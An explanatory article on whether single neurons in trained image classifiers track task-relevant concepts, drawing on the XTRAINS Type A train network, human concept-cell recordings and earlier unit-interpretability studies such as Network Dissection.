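# Concept cells in artificial neural networks: testing whether single neurons track the concepts a task requires

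## The hypothesis and the example used to test it

A concept neuron is a neuron in an artificial neural network whose output distinguishes inputs that contain a concept from inputs that lack it. For example, its output might differ between pictures of trains with and without a passenger car. The term echoes the "concept cells" of neuroscience, neurons in the human brain that respond to one person or thing across different pictures and names. In *On Modifying a Neural Network's Perception* (2023), Manuel de Sousa Ribeiro and João Leite, computer scientists at NOVA University Lisbon, hypothesised that artificial networks develop similar neurons for the concepts relevant to their task, without being designed to. They published a revised version in 2025 as *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*.

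A network that classifies pictures computes many intermediate numbers that have no labeled meaning. Many explanation methods point to the pixels that contributed most to the network's answer. User studies cited by de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite found that people often disregard such explanations or get little from them. Someone who asks why a picture counts as a freight train expects to hear about a freight wagon. If an engineer knew which neuron represented "passenger car", they could read its value to learn whether the network had detected one, check that against the picture, and change the value to see what answer the network would then give.

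### Neurons, layers and training

An artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice of function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The one number that comes out is the neuron's activation:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

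Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's the weights, b the constant and f the nonlinear function. In a trained network the weights stay fixed while the activation changes with the input, so a thousand pictures produce a thousand activations for each neuron. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), a paper on interpreting the neurons of image classifiers, calls this collection the neuron's activation distribution. A neuron tracks a concept if its activations for pictures with the concept are separate from its activations for pictures without it.

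Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the pixels as input, each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it, and the last gives the answer. Networks that process images usually begin with convolutional layers, where each neuron takes input from a small patch and neurons at different positions share the same weights, so the layer detects the same small pattern wherever it occurs. The final layers are usually dense, meaning that every neuron takes input from the whole layer before it and can combine evidence from across the image.

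Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. People supply example inputs with the right answers, called labels, and the network computes its own answers. A loss function measures how wrong those answers are, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, many thousands of times over. For a yes-or-no task, the network outputs a number p between 0 and 1, and the usual loss is −ln p when the right answer is yes and −ln(1 − p) when it is no. If the right answer is yes, an output of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05, and an output of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3. The formula uses only the network's final output and doesn't specify what neurons in the middle should respond to, so any concept neuron there is a by-product of getting the answers right.

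### One neuron or many

Suppose a network's task depends on whether a train has a passenger car. In a single-neuron code, one neuron has a high activation when a passenger car is present and a low one otherwise (or the reverse), so its activation is enough to tell whether the train has one. In a distributed code, this information is encoded in a pattern over many neurons and can't be recovered from any one of them alone.

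A network can carry a concept almost perfectly even when a search for a concept neuron would find nothing. Suppose 400 neurons vary independently, and a passenger car raises the average activation of each by a fifth of its standard deviation. Guesses about whether a car is present would be right about 54% of the time if based on a single neuron, barely better than chance, but about 98% of the time if based on the sum of all 400.

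There are general reasons to expect distributed codes. A single-neuron code needs a separate neuron for every concept, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) adds that one would not expect such a system to generalise efficiently to new but related inputs. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) explains the limit on the number of concepts geometrically. A layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, where a concept with its own neuron has its own axis. If there are more independent concepts than neurons, there are too few axes for each concept to have its own, and no other set of perpendicular directions is large enough either. The network can still store the extra concepts by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. As a side effect, this produces polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated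 concepts.

Polysemantic neurons are common in practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on network internals, reports that early work tried to find each neuron's function, but follow-up studies found individual neurons that responded strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) warn that superposition can undermine any explanation that uses the single neuron as its unit.

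This argument applies most strongly to networks with broad tasks, such as predicting all kinds of text. A network that only has to recognise one type of train needs few concepts and may have enough neurons to give each one its own neuron. But the loss doesn't reward it for doing so. Theory therefore doesn't settle what happens in a small task, and finding out requires examining a trained network.

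### The trains

To test the hypothesis properly, an experimenter needs pictures labeled for every concept of interest and a statement of how those concepts combine into the network's answer. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite found no popular benchmark that offers both, so they used XTRAINS, a dataset made for the purpose and described in *Explainable Abstract Trains Dataset* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Krippahl and Leite, 2020). It holds 500,000 pictures of 152 by 152 pixels, each showing a simple drawing of a train over a random fragment of a photograph.

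A program draws the trains, each with a locomotive and between one and four wagons. A wagon is 34 pixels long with probability one third and 24 pixels long otherwise. It has one of six wall shapes and one of five roof shapes, and can carry squares, circles, triangles, diamonds or hexagons in several sizes. The program also tilts the train by up to 30 degrees, thickens some walls at random and leaves out up to a tenth of the train's pixels. Because of this variation, no fixed group of pixels identifies a passenger car. Each picture has 39 yes-or-no labels and 8 numerical ones, such as the number of wagons.

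The concepts have plain visual meanings. A passenger car is a wagon with at least one circle inside. A freight wagon holds shapes that are not circles, and an empty wagon holds nothing. A reinforced car has two lines for each side wall where other wagons have one. An ontology, which is a set of logical statements that define concepts and relate them to one another, builds larger concepts out of these. Three of its statements fix the type of train at issue here:

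- TypeA ≡ WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain
- ∃has.ReinforcedCar ⊓ ∃has.PassengerCar ⊑ WarTrain
- EmptyTrain ≡ ∀has.(EmptyWagon ⊔ Locomotive) ⊓ ∃has.EmptyWagon

A Type A train is a war train or an empty train. Any train with a reinforced car and a passenger car is a war train. An empty train has at least one empty wagon and consists only of empty wagons and a locomotive. Strictly read, the war train rule gives a sufficient condition but not a necessary one, so it allows other kinds of war train, but the labels do not. *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, 2021) limits Type A, in its verbal description, to trains that have both a wagon with a circle and a wagon with doubled walls, and trains with no shapes in any wagon.

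| Train | Passenger car | Reinforced car | Type A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A circle in one wagon, doubled walls on another | yes | yes | yes, a war train |
| A circle in one wagon, ordinary walls throughout | yes | no | no |
| A triangle in one wagon, doubled walls on another | no | yes | no |
| Nothing in any wagon | no | yes or no | yes, an empty train |

A train with a passenger car is Type A if it also has a reinforced car, but not otherwise, because a train with a passenger car cannot be empty. Other concepts, such as a long wagon or an open roof, are just as visible and have their own labels, but they are not part of the definition of Type A. The two kinds of concept can be compared because they appear in the same images.

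### The Type A network

The network under test is a classifier that outputs only whether a picture shows a Type A train. It comes from a 2022 paper by João Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro, Ricardo Gonçalves and Leite. In *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, a review of that paper, Fulde (2023) describes it as a convolutional network with dense layers at the end. Its makers trained it on 25,000 pictures, and it then classified about 99% of 10,000 new ones correctly. Half of the new pictures showed Type A trains, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

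The training used only the Type A label. In their 2021 paper, De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite state that neither the other labels nor the ontology played any part in developing or training that paper's networks, which have the same design. If a neuron in such a network tracks reinforced cars, it does so either because the distinction helped predict the Type A label or by accident.

The network has about two million neurons, mostly because Fulde counts every number in a layer's output as a neuron, and a convolutional layer applies each detector at many positions. A layer with 32 detectors, applied at every one of the 23,104 pixels of an XTRAINS picture, would have about 740,000 neurons. Most neurons therefore depend on a small patch of the picture, which makes them poor candidates for tracking a concept like "has a passenger car somewhere".

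### Fixing a concept by examples

The network can't interpret the term "passenger car", so the experimenter has to represent the concept in a form that can be compared with a neuron's activations. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite represent each concept C with a set of positive samples P, pictures in which C is present, and a set of negative samples N, pictures in which it is absent. They call the pair an "extensional definition", which conveys a concept's meaning by listing cases. Most of their experiments use 200 pictures of each kind. The experimenter shows all 400 to the network, records every neuron's activations, and gives each neuron a sensitivity score from 0 to 1 for how well its activations separate the two sets.

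Other researchers use much the same method. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), a paper on language models, breaks any such reading into a set of inputs and a rule that turns the resulting activations into one statement per neuron. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026), also on language models, uses sentences labelled with the concept as positive examples and all other sentences as negative examples. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) generalises the idea by treating a concept as a function that assigns each picture a probability. It also states the common working criterion that a neuron represents a concept if its activation can successfully classify that concept.

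Concepts of this kind are human-defined, because a person picks the concept and a person, or a program that a person wrote, decides which pictures count as cases of it. The network may also hold concepts that nobody thought to ask about. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls these machine-specific, meaning units of information that a network reuses coherently but that no natural human description fits, and notes that research has mostly neglected them. A test with positive and negative samples cannot discover such a concept. If the test found no neuron for "passenger car", the network might still sort trains by some other distinction that works equally well.

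Another weakness of defining a concept by examples is that the two sets can differ in more than the intended concept. Longer trains are more likely to have a wagon that carries a circle, so in a random sample the trains with passenger cars will be longer on average than the trains without. A neuron that responds to length would then score better than chance as a passenger-car neuron. It could not score perfectly, because many long trains carry no circles, so a moderate score is much weaker evidence that a neuron tracks the concept than a nearly perfect one.

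### Three claims that can fail separately

In 2025, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite hypothesized that a network has some neurons that behave like concept cells for the concepts related to its task. A concept counts as related, or relevant, roughly when its presence can, together with other facts, establish that a train is Type A. The hypothesis is more modest than the old idea of one neuron for one concept, because many neurons can track the same concept and none of them has to ignore everything else. It still combines several claims.

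One claim is that, for a relevant concept, some single neurons separate the positive samples from the negative ones. This is stronger than claiming that the network carries the concept. Researchers usually test the weaker claim with a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept from the activations of many neurons. For instance, de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *Concept Probing*, study which layer of a network such a probe should read from. If a probe detected reinforced cars in the Type A network almost without error, but no individual neuron did much better than chance, the network would carry the concept in a distributed code and the claim about single neurons would be false. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, also distinguishes learning a human concept from storing it in a single unit. Freiesleben accepted that networks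 probably learn some human concepts, but judged the evidence that single units store them to be very weak.

The hypothesis also predicts that no neuron will separate the samples for a concept the task does not need. A neuron that picked out open-roofed wagons almost perfectly would count against it. So would many such neurons for long wagons, and high scores for relevant concepts would then be much less interesting, because the network would seem to register whatever is visible. Weak separation would not count against the hypothesis, because it can arise by chance or from overlap between concepts. A neuron whose activation was unrelated to the concept would have about a 1 in 25,000 chance of sorting at least 240 of 400 pictures correctly, so about 80 of the network's two million neurons would be expected to do so by luck. As an example of overlap, the ontology classes a train with a freight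 wagon, a passenger car and an empty wagon as a mixed train, so a passenger-car neuron will partly separate mixed trains from the rest even though Type A does not depend on mixed trains.

Finally, the network has to use the neurons. An activation can track a concept faithfully but have no effect on the answer, for example because later layers give it a weight close to zero. Even high scores cannot rule this out, so the experimenter has to intervene. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite use injection. While the network processes a picture, they replace the activations of a concept's neurons with values typical of the concept being "present" or "absent". For example, a train with a passenger car and no reinforced car is not Type A, but if they inject "reinforced car", the ontology requires the answer to change to Type A. If the answer stayed the same, that would suggest that the network does not rely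 on those neurons, or that it also keeps the same information elsewhere. If the answer changed when the ontology requires no change, that would mean the intervention disturbs the network in some way unrelated to the concept.

How much a single failure would damage the hypothesis depends on how generally it is stated. In 2023 de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite concluded that one can identify such neurons "as long as those concepts are relevant" to the task, and one relevant concept without a neuron would contradict that. In 2025 they wrote more cautiously that such neurons often exist for some relevant concepts, and that their results do not guarantee one for any given concept. One exception would not contradict this weaker version. A critic would have to show that relevant concepts usually lack such neurons.

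## Concept cells in the human brain

The analogy behind the hypothesis comes from recordings of single neurons in people with epilepsy. Neurons emit brief electrical pulses called spikes, and researchers measure a neuron's response to a picture by counting its spikes. Some neurons fire in response to pictures of one particular person or thing and rarely fire otherwise. Neuroscientists had argued for decades about whether such cells could exist.

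### From gnostic neurons to the grandmother cell

The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed concept cells in detail in 1967, calling them "gnostic" neurons. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces his proposal to three lines of work. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown that cells at successive stages of the visual system respond to increasingly specific patterns. Damage to part of the temporal lobe had made monkeys worse at telling objects apart by sight, and some people with brain injuries had lost the ability to recognise one kind of thing, such as faces. Konorski inferred that the visual hierarchy continues up to single neurons for faces, hands, places and other familiar sights.

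The better-known name, "grandmother cell", comes from a joke that Jerry Lettvin, who taught at MIT, told students around 1969. An imaginary neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, in any pose or medium, and removes them all from a patient's brain. The patient still remembers a red dress that walked around the house, but not who wore it. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. Textbooks mostly used the term as a contrast to the rival view, population coding, in which the code is distributed across many cells. One cell responds to wrinkles, another to white hair, and a third to several old women, and only the pattern across all of them identifies the grandmother.

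In Lettvin's story, the surgeon had to remove thousands of cells, so the original idea did not require a concept to depend on a single cell. Gross's definition also allows many cells for the same grandmother, provided that each responds only to her. The early animal evidence did not meet that condition. From 1969, Gross and colleagues reported neurons in monkeys that fired selectively to faces, but even the most selective usually fired, more weakly, to a variety of individual faces.

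### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) provided human evidence from eight patients with epilepsy that drugs could not control. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began, placing them solely according to medical need. Fine wires at the tips picked up spikes from nearby cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and is essential for memory. Software then sorted the spikes by shape to identify which came from the same cell. Sometimes it could not separate neighbouring cells, so researchers count "units", each either one cell or a small cluster.

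In a morning session, the patients saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. Each picture was shown six times, for one second each time. If a picture made a unit fire, the researchers showed three to eight different pictures of the same person or thing in a later session. The patients only had to press a key to say whether each picture contained a human face.

Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture. One unit in a patient's hippocampus fired at all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, and hardly or not at all at the other 80 pictures. Quian Quiroga and colleagues measured this selectivity with the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a random one of those seven photographs produces more spikes than a random one of the other 80 pictures. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, and this unit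 scored 1.00. If its firing had nothing to do with her, the chance of all seven photographs ranking above the other 80 would be about one in six billion.

The perfect score depends on how the researchers divided the pictures. The unit did not respond to photographs of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, and the analysis counted these among the "other" pictures. If the concept is "Aniston is in the picture", these photographs count as positive and the score falls. A neuron's score in an artificial network likewise depends on which samples are counted as positive and which as negative.

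Quian Quiroga and colleagues called a unit's response invariant if its score for one person or thing beat its scores for 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 met this criterion, with a median score of 0.94. One fired at photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry", but not at pictures of Catwoman that did not show Berry. Written words share no visual features with a photograph, so the response to her name is the best evidence that the unit tracked Berry herself rather than her appearance. Only eight of the 132 units responded selectively to both an individual and the matching name.

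Another unit fired at pictures of the Sydney Opera House, at the words "Sydney Opera", and at pictures of the Baha'i Temple, which the patient mistook for the Opera House. Its response followed the patient's classification, so an experimenter using the correct labels would have counted the response to the temple as an error.

### Many cells for one concept, several concepts for one cell

Many neurons in the medial temporal lobe must respond to each concept. The region has roughly a billion neurons. If only one responded to each concept, a session that recorded 50 neurons and tested 100 concepts would have about a 1 in 200,000 chance of finding a neuron that responded to any of them. Researchers find such neurons in most patients.

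Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated how many. They defined sparseness, a, as the fraction of all the things a person can recognise that make a given cell respond. For a strict grandmother cell, a is one divided by the number of such things. In a fully distributed code it is about one half. They treated every response as yes or no, assumed that cells respond independently and share the same a, and began by treating every value of a from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If a cell responds to s of S pictures, Bayes' rule then gives this probability density for a:

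f(a | s) = (S + 1) · C(S, s) · a^s · (1 − a)^(S − s)

Here C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures out of S, and S − s is the number of pictures without a response.

A cell that responds to one of 100 pictures gets an average estimate of about 2%, and a cell that responds to none gets about 1%. One unresponsive cell is weak evidence, but forty cells that don't respond to any of the same hundred pictures suggest a much lower value. Waydo and colleagues therefore extended the calculation to whole sessions and applied it to 1,425 units from 34 sessions. The average estimate was 0.54% with a strict response threshold and 1.2% with a looser one, and they settled on a likely range of 0.2% to 1%. At 0.54%, a typical picture activates about 5 million of the billion neurons. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object, each cell responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them.

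They regarded these figures as upper bounds because most neurons near an electrode stay silent for a whole session and are never counted, and because the patients saw familiar things, which tend to produce more responses. In *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014) attribute to the same work an estimate of under a million cells per concept, but the original paper gives 2 to 5 million.

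The assumption that all cells are equally sparse looks doubtful. At a sparseness of 0.54%, the model predicts about 16 responsive units in a typical session. The actual average was about 8, yet these responded to almost as many pictures as the model predicted, so a minority of cells seems to produce a disproportionate share of the responses. Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, reanalysed the 2005 data without that assumption and found two populations, one of under about 5% of cells with a distributed code and the other, containing the rest, with a much sparser one. Few cells may therefore respond to anything near the average of 50 to 150 concepts.

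Direct evidence that one cell responds to several concepts is weaker than the estimate suggests. Eight of the 51 invariant units in the 2005 study responded to two different individuals or objects, but six of those eight were clusters, in which two cells responding to one concept each would look the same as one cell responding to both. When a cell does respond to several concepts, they are often related. Rey and colleagues list Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, who starred in the same television series, and Luke Skywalker and Yoda from *Star Wars*. A polysemantic neuron in an artificial network, by contrast, responds to concepts with no apparent connection.

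Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, argues that grandmother cells are common, and counts cells for whole categories, such as animals or houses, among them. By that definition, a cell that responds to both Skywalker and Yoda is a grandmother cell for Jedi. The dispute is therefore partly about words, because almost any set of related things can be described as one broader concept. A strict grandmother cell responds to only one concept, and an experiment could confirm this only by showing the patient everything the patient knows.

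### How the count depends on the definition

The share of neurons that qualify as concept cells varies widely between studies, mostly because the tests differ. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients. They found that 339 units responded to at least one picture and 314 responded to exactly one. Only 86 of these also responded to the written name of what the picture showed, and they reserved the term "concept cell" for those.

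Kyzar, Kamiński and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset of human-single neuron activity during a Sternberg working memory task*, used the term "concept cell" much more loosely. A cell qualified if its firing varied with the picture shown and its strongest response exceeded its responses to the other pictures, with both tests at the 5% significance level. The cell did not have to respond to a name or to a second picture of the same thing. About a third of medial temporal cells met these criteria. That is too many to be explained by chance, but a cell that responds to a colour or an outline in one photograph would meet the criteria as easily as a cell that responds to the person in it.

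In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021) required each concept neuron to respond to exactly one of four pictures and to fire more at written questions that named the picture's subject than at questions that did not.

| Study | Requirement | Units recorded | Units that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyzar and colleagues | One picture produces the strongest response | 449 | 138 (about a third) |
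| Niediek and colleagues | Response to exactly one picture | 1,415 | 314 (22%) |
| Niediek and colleagues | The same, and a response to its written name | 1,415 | 86 (6%) |
| Quian Quiroga and colleagues | Different pictures of one thing stand out from the rest | 993 | 51 (5%) |
| Bausch and colleagues | Response to one picture and to questions that name it | 2,512 | 61 (2%) |

The percentages also depend on the pictures and on where the electrodes were. Niediek and colleagues point out that any of their silent units might have qualified if the patient had seen the right picture. In their data, 43% of the selective units in the amygdala also responded to the name, compared with 12% in the parahippocampal cortex, a neighbouring area that responds to scenes. Mackay, Reber and colleagues (2024), in *Concept and location neurons in the human brain*, cite earlier studies in which, with the parahippocampal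 cortex excluded, 53% to 77% of selective neurons passed various tests of invariance.

The test of the Type A network comes closest to the 2005 requirement, since a neuron must respond to passenger cars across many different drawings. The name test has no equivalent here because the network takes only pictures as input. That test needs a network that handles both images and text, such as OpenAI's CLIP.

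### Tuning and the task

The hypothesis about networks ties concept neurons to the network's task. Human concept cells do not fit this pattern if "the task" means what patients do during the experiment. In the 2005 experiment, patients only had to report whether a picture showed a face. Recognising Aniston would be enough to answer, but patients did not need to tell her apart from Halle Berry, and several units still responded selectively to one of the two.

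Niediek and colleagues identified concept cells before giving patients the task. They screened each patient in the morning, chose up to twelve pictures that had made cells respond, and wrote a short story linking them. A second screening that evening, before the patients saw the story, confirmed the responses to the pictures and names. The patients then learned the story and recalled its items in order. Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more when the patient was about to recall the concept they responded to, with no picture on the screen. The task therefore engaged cells that already responded to these concepts, whereas training an artificial network on a task shapes all of its weights.

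A network's training may be more comparable to a patient's life than to an hour in hospital. Rey and colleagues report that pictures of relatives and of the researchers themselves were the most likely to produce responses, followed by celebrities and then strangers. The patients had not known the researchers before their hospital stay, so some cells must have acquired these responses within days. Relevance therefore seems to matter, in the sense of importance to the person. Three logical statements determine which trains are Type A, but nobody can list the concepts that a person's life requires. Without such a list, we cannot tell from the recordings whether irrelevant concepts lack cells.

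A task can still affect when an existing concept cell fires. Bausch and colleagues showed patients a question such as "Bigger?", followed by two pictures, and asked which picture fitted. One cell responded to a picture of a tie. When a strawberry followed the tie, the cell fired again, although it did not normally respond to strawberries. Of the 61 concept cells, 33 behaved like this. The second response came about 400 milliseconds later than a direct one. The effect disappeared when patients only counted red crosses between the pictures, and when they compared both pictures with a third thing. Across the group, it was also absent when patients judged which picture was brighter.

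The strawberry responses would count as errors if an experimenter labelled each trial by the picture on the screen, but as correct if the label were what the patient had to think about. The Type A network avoids this ambiguity because it processes each picture separately and keeps nothing from the one before. The same picture therefore always gives the same activations, so the network also lacks this kind of flexibility.

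### Memories decoded without selective cells

Concept cells are only one way the brain represents concepts, and for some purposes they may not be the main one. In *Reading specific memories from human neurons before and after sleep*, Ding, Dunn and colleagues (2025) had ten patients watch a 42-minute episode of the television series *24* and later describe it from memory. For each patient, they trained a neural network to detect eight concepts, including characters and places, from spikes recorded during the viewing, then ran it on spikes recorded during recall. In the seconds before a patient mentioned a concept, the network's output for that concept tended to rise, both before and after a night's sleep.

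To test whether selective cells explained this, they examined 626 units and found 37 that fired selectively when one particular character was on screen. Concepts with selective units were no easier to decode. Their median score before sleep was 65, compared with 76 for concepts without selective units, on a scale where 50 is chance. That difference is small enough to be luck. A simpler decoder that relied on how strongly each channel's firing followed a concept failed. The successful decoder probably used combinations of spikes across channels and times.

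The small sample limits what this result can show about concept cells. With about 63 units per patient and a sparseness of 0.54%, only about 30% of recordings would include a cell for a given character. Ding and colleagues suggest that recording so few neurons limits decoding from selective cells. Millions of unrecorded cells might have tracked the same character. But the result shows that a concept can be decoded from a group of recorded neurons even when none of them is selective for it, as a distributed code predicts.

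Other recordings from the same region gave similar results. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) recorded 4,917 units while patients looked at 100 images from ten categories (*Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*). Classifiers trained on the units' joint activity could identify the category of images not used in training. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) also found information about five categories spread across groups of hippocampal neurons. Selective cells and distributed patterns evidently coexist, so finding one does not rule out the other.

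The recordings also do not establish what the brain does with its concept cells. Roy describes an experiment in which patients saw two superimposed images and tried to make one of them clearer by thinking about it, while a computer adjusted the display according to the firing of four selected neurons. They succeeded in 69% of 864 trials. The computer used the cells, but the experiment does not show whether the patients' memory depends on them. To find out, researchers would have to switch chosen cells on or off. Optogenetics, the model for injection in artificial networks, does this with light in animals but is not available for humans.

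### From brains to trained classifiers

Brain research is most useful to people studying artificial neural networks as a source of definitions. It distinguishes neurons that respond to one picture, neurons that respond to many pictures of the same thing, and neurons that also respond to its name. Anyone who claims to have found a concept neuron should specify which kind they mean.

Research on concept cells in the brain also gives a reason to examine neurons one at a time. These cells went unnoticed for a long time partly because they rarely fire. Rey and colleagues show a unit that responded to the Taj Mahal but produced only 1% of the spikes recorded on its wire, so its response was invisible until software separated the cells' signals. Averages over many neurons can hide a few very informative ones. In an artificial network, an experimenter can record every neuron without error and show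 the network thousands of pictures, so the search can be far more thorough than in any patient.

None of this is a reason to expect concept neurons in a trained classifier. Rey and colleagues mention a computer model of vision that learned, without labels, to recognise people and objects across different views, but its designers had imposed a sparse code on it. The loss that trained the Type A network imposes no such code. Concept cells also belong to a memory system, and a network that sorts pictures has more in common with the visual areas that feed that system. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) contrast concept cells with the more distributed representations of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. In monkeys, the last of the visual areas before the memory system mostly uses a distributed code, although one patch of it contains cells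 that respond to individual faces from any angle.

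## Earlier evidence for and against single-neuron concepts in networks

Between 2014 and 2021, researchers reported single neurons that responded to objects, the tone of a review or famous people, in networks that nobody had designed to have such neurons. These findings made it plausible that a train classifier would develop a neuron for passenger cars. Critics then questioned how closely the activity of such neurons matches the concepts and how much the networks depend on them.

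Most of this work concerns convolutional networks and counts neurons differently from Fulde. A "unit" is one detector together with every position where the network applies it, so it produces a map of activations for each picture. By that count, a convolutional layer has a few hundred units instead of hundreds of thousands of neurons.

### Object detectors in a network that names scenes

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, examined a network that classifies photographs by the kind of place they show. The network was trained on 2.4 million photographs, each labeled with one of 205 scenes, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery", but not with the objects in it. It chose the right scene half the time.

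For each unit, Zhou and colleagues took the 60 pictures that activated it most and highlighted the region responsible. To estimate the size of the region a unit responds to, they covered a small patch of a picture at about 5,000 positions in turn and recorded where this changed the activation. Online workers then named a theme that the 60 regions shared and marked the pictures that did not fit. The share that did fit is the unit's precision, and about 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. In the last convolutional layer, 141 of 256 units detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type.

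Zhou and colleagues also tested two possible reasons why these objects had units and others did not. The first is that these objects are common. In 8,220 pictures with every object labelled, the correlation between how often an object appeared and how many units detected it was 0.54. The second is that they help to tell scenes apart. The team identified the most informative object for each scene category and counted how often each object came first. That count had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of units. Taken separately, the squared correlations mean that usefulness accounts for about 71% of the variation in the number of units, and frequency for about 29%.

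This is the closest early precedent for comparing relevant concepts with those that are merely present. It supports the idea that a task shapes which units a network develops, but it comes from one network, and frequency and usefulness overlap as explanations because an object has to appear fairly often to be useful. Relevance is also statistical here. A bed is strong evidence for a bedroom, but no definition determines which objects are relevant in the way the ontology does for Type A trains.

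### Measuring the overlap between a unit and a concept

Asking people to name themes is slow and depends on what they notice. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers with a calculation. They assembled a collection of pictures in which people had labelled the pixels belonging to each of 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to whole objects. For each unit, the method has four steps:

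1. Show the network all the pictures and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its picture and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the pixels labelled as the concept.

The comparison uses a measure called intersection over union, or IoU, which adds up pixels over all the pictures:

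IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both)

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeded 0.04, and labeled it with its best-scoring concept.

That threshold is low. If the marked and labelled regions are the same size, an IoU of 0.04 means that only about 8% of each overlaps the other. But a unit that fired at random positions would score at most about 0.005. The fixed 0.5% also limits the score for large concepts. If a concept fills 5% of all pixels, a unit that marked only pixels inside it would score at most about 0.1. A low IoU can therefore come from poor detection or from a mismatch in size.

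For example, in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found an airplane unit in VGG-16, a larger scene classifier. Its IoU was only 0.09, but when they used its highest activation in each picture to tell airplanes from everything else in a different collection of photographs, it was right 85.6% of the time, averaged over the two groups. The training data had no airplane label, but it had scene labels such as "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", so airplanes were relevant to the task.

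The 2017 study also tested whether single units detect concepts more often than other directions in a layer's activation space, which are weighted sums of units. Bau and colleagues took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier and applied a random rotation, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all 256. The rotation loses no information, because a later layer could undo it and give exactly the same answers. But the rotated units detected 80% fewer distinct concepts, so training had aligned concepts with single units much more than chance would.

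However, random mixtures are a weak baseline. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes later work in which Fong and a colleague fitted a weighted combination of units to each concept and found that it represented the concept better than a single unit did. A fitted combination can hardly do worse, since it could put all its weight on the best unit. Fong's result and the rotation result are compatible if a concept is represented mostly in one unit and partly in others.

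Bau and colleagues compared networks with similar designs but different tasks. Training on scene classification produced detectors for the most concepts. A network that predicted the sound accompanying a video frame had some detectors for objects that make sounds, such as people and cars. A network that added colour to grey pictures had almost no colour detectors. They hypothesised that the units represent concepts the main task requires, and de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite later proposed a similar idea.

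The colouring network is poor evidence for it. Colour was highly relevant to that network, which had to predict it, and the obvious reason it had no colour detectors is that its input contained no colour. A scene classifier provides a better hint. Widening its last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units produced detectors for many more concepts, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few. Bau and colleagues suggested that the network might have reached the limit of its capacity to separate concepts, or that only a limited number of concepts help with naming scenes.

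### Switching units off

Overlap between a unit's activity and a concept can't show whether the network uses that unit. So in 2020 Bau and colleagues ablated units in VGG-16 by setting their output to zero, without retraining the network. They then measured how well it could still tell one scene from all the others, in a test where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

For ski resorts, the intact network scored 81.4%. The four units that lowered the score most when removed individually detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four lowered the score to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important of the layer's 512 units lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 scenes barely changed. When only those 20 units were kept in the layer, the score was 77.7%. Other scenes gave similar results, with an average score of 53.0% after each scene's 20 most important units were removed.

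A small group of units therefore carries most of the information the network uses to recognise a given scene. This doesn't show that each unit carries the concept it is named after, because Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units by how much removing them damaged recognition of the scene, not by how well they matched a concept. A more direct test would be to ablate all the snow detectors and check whether the network had lost the concept of snow in particular.

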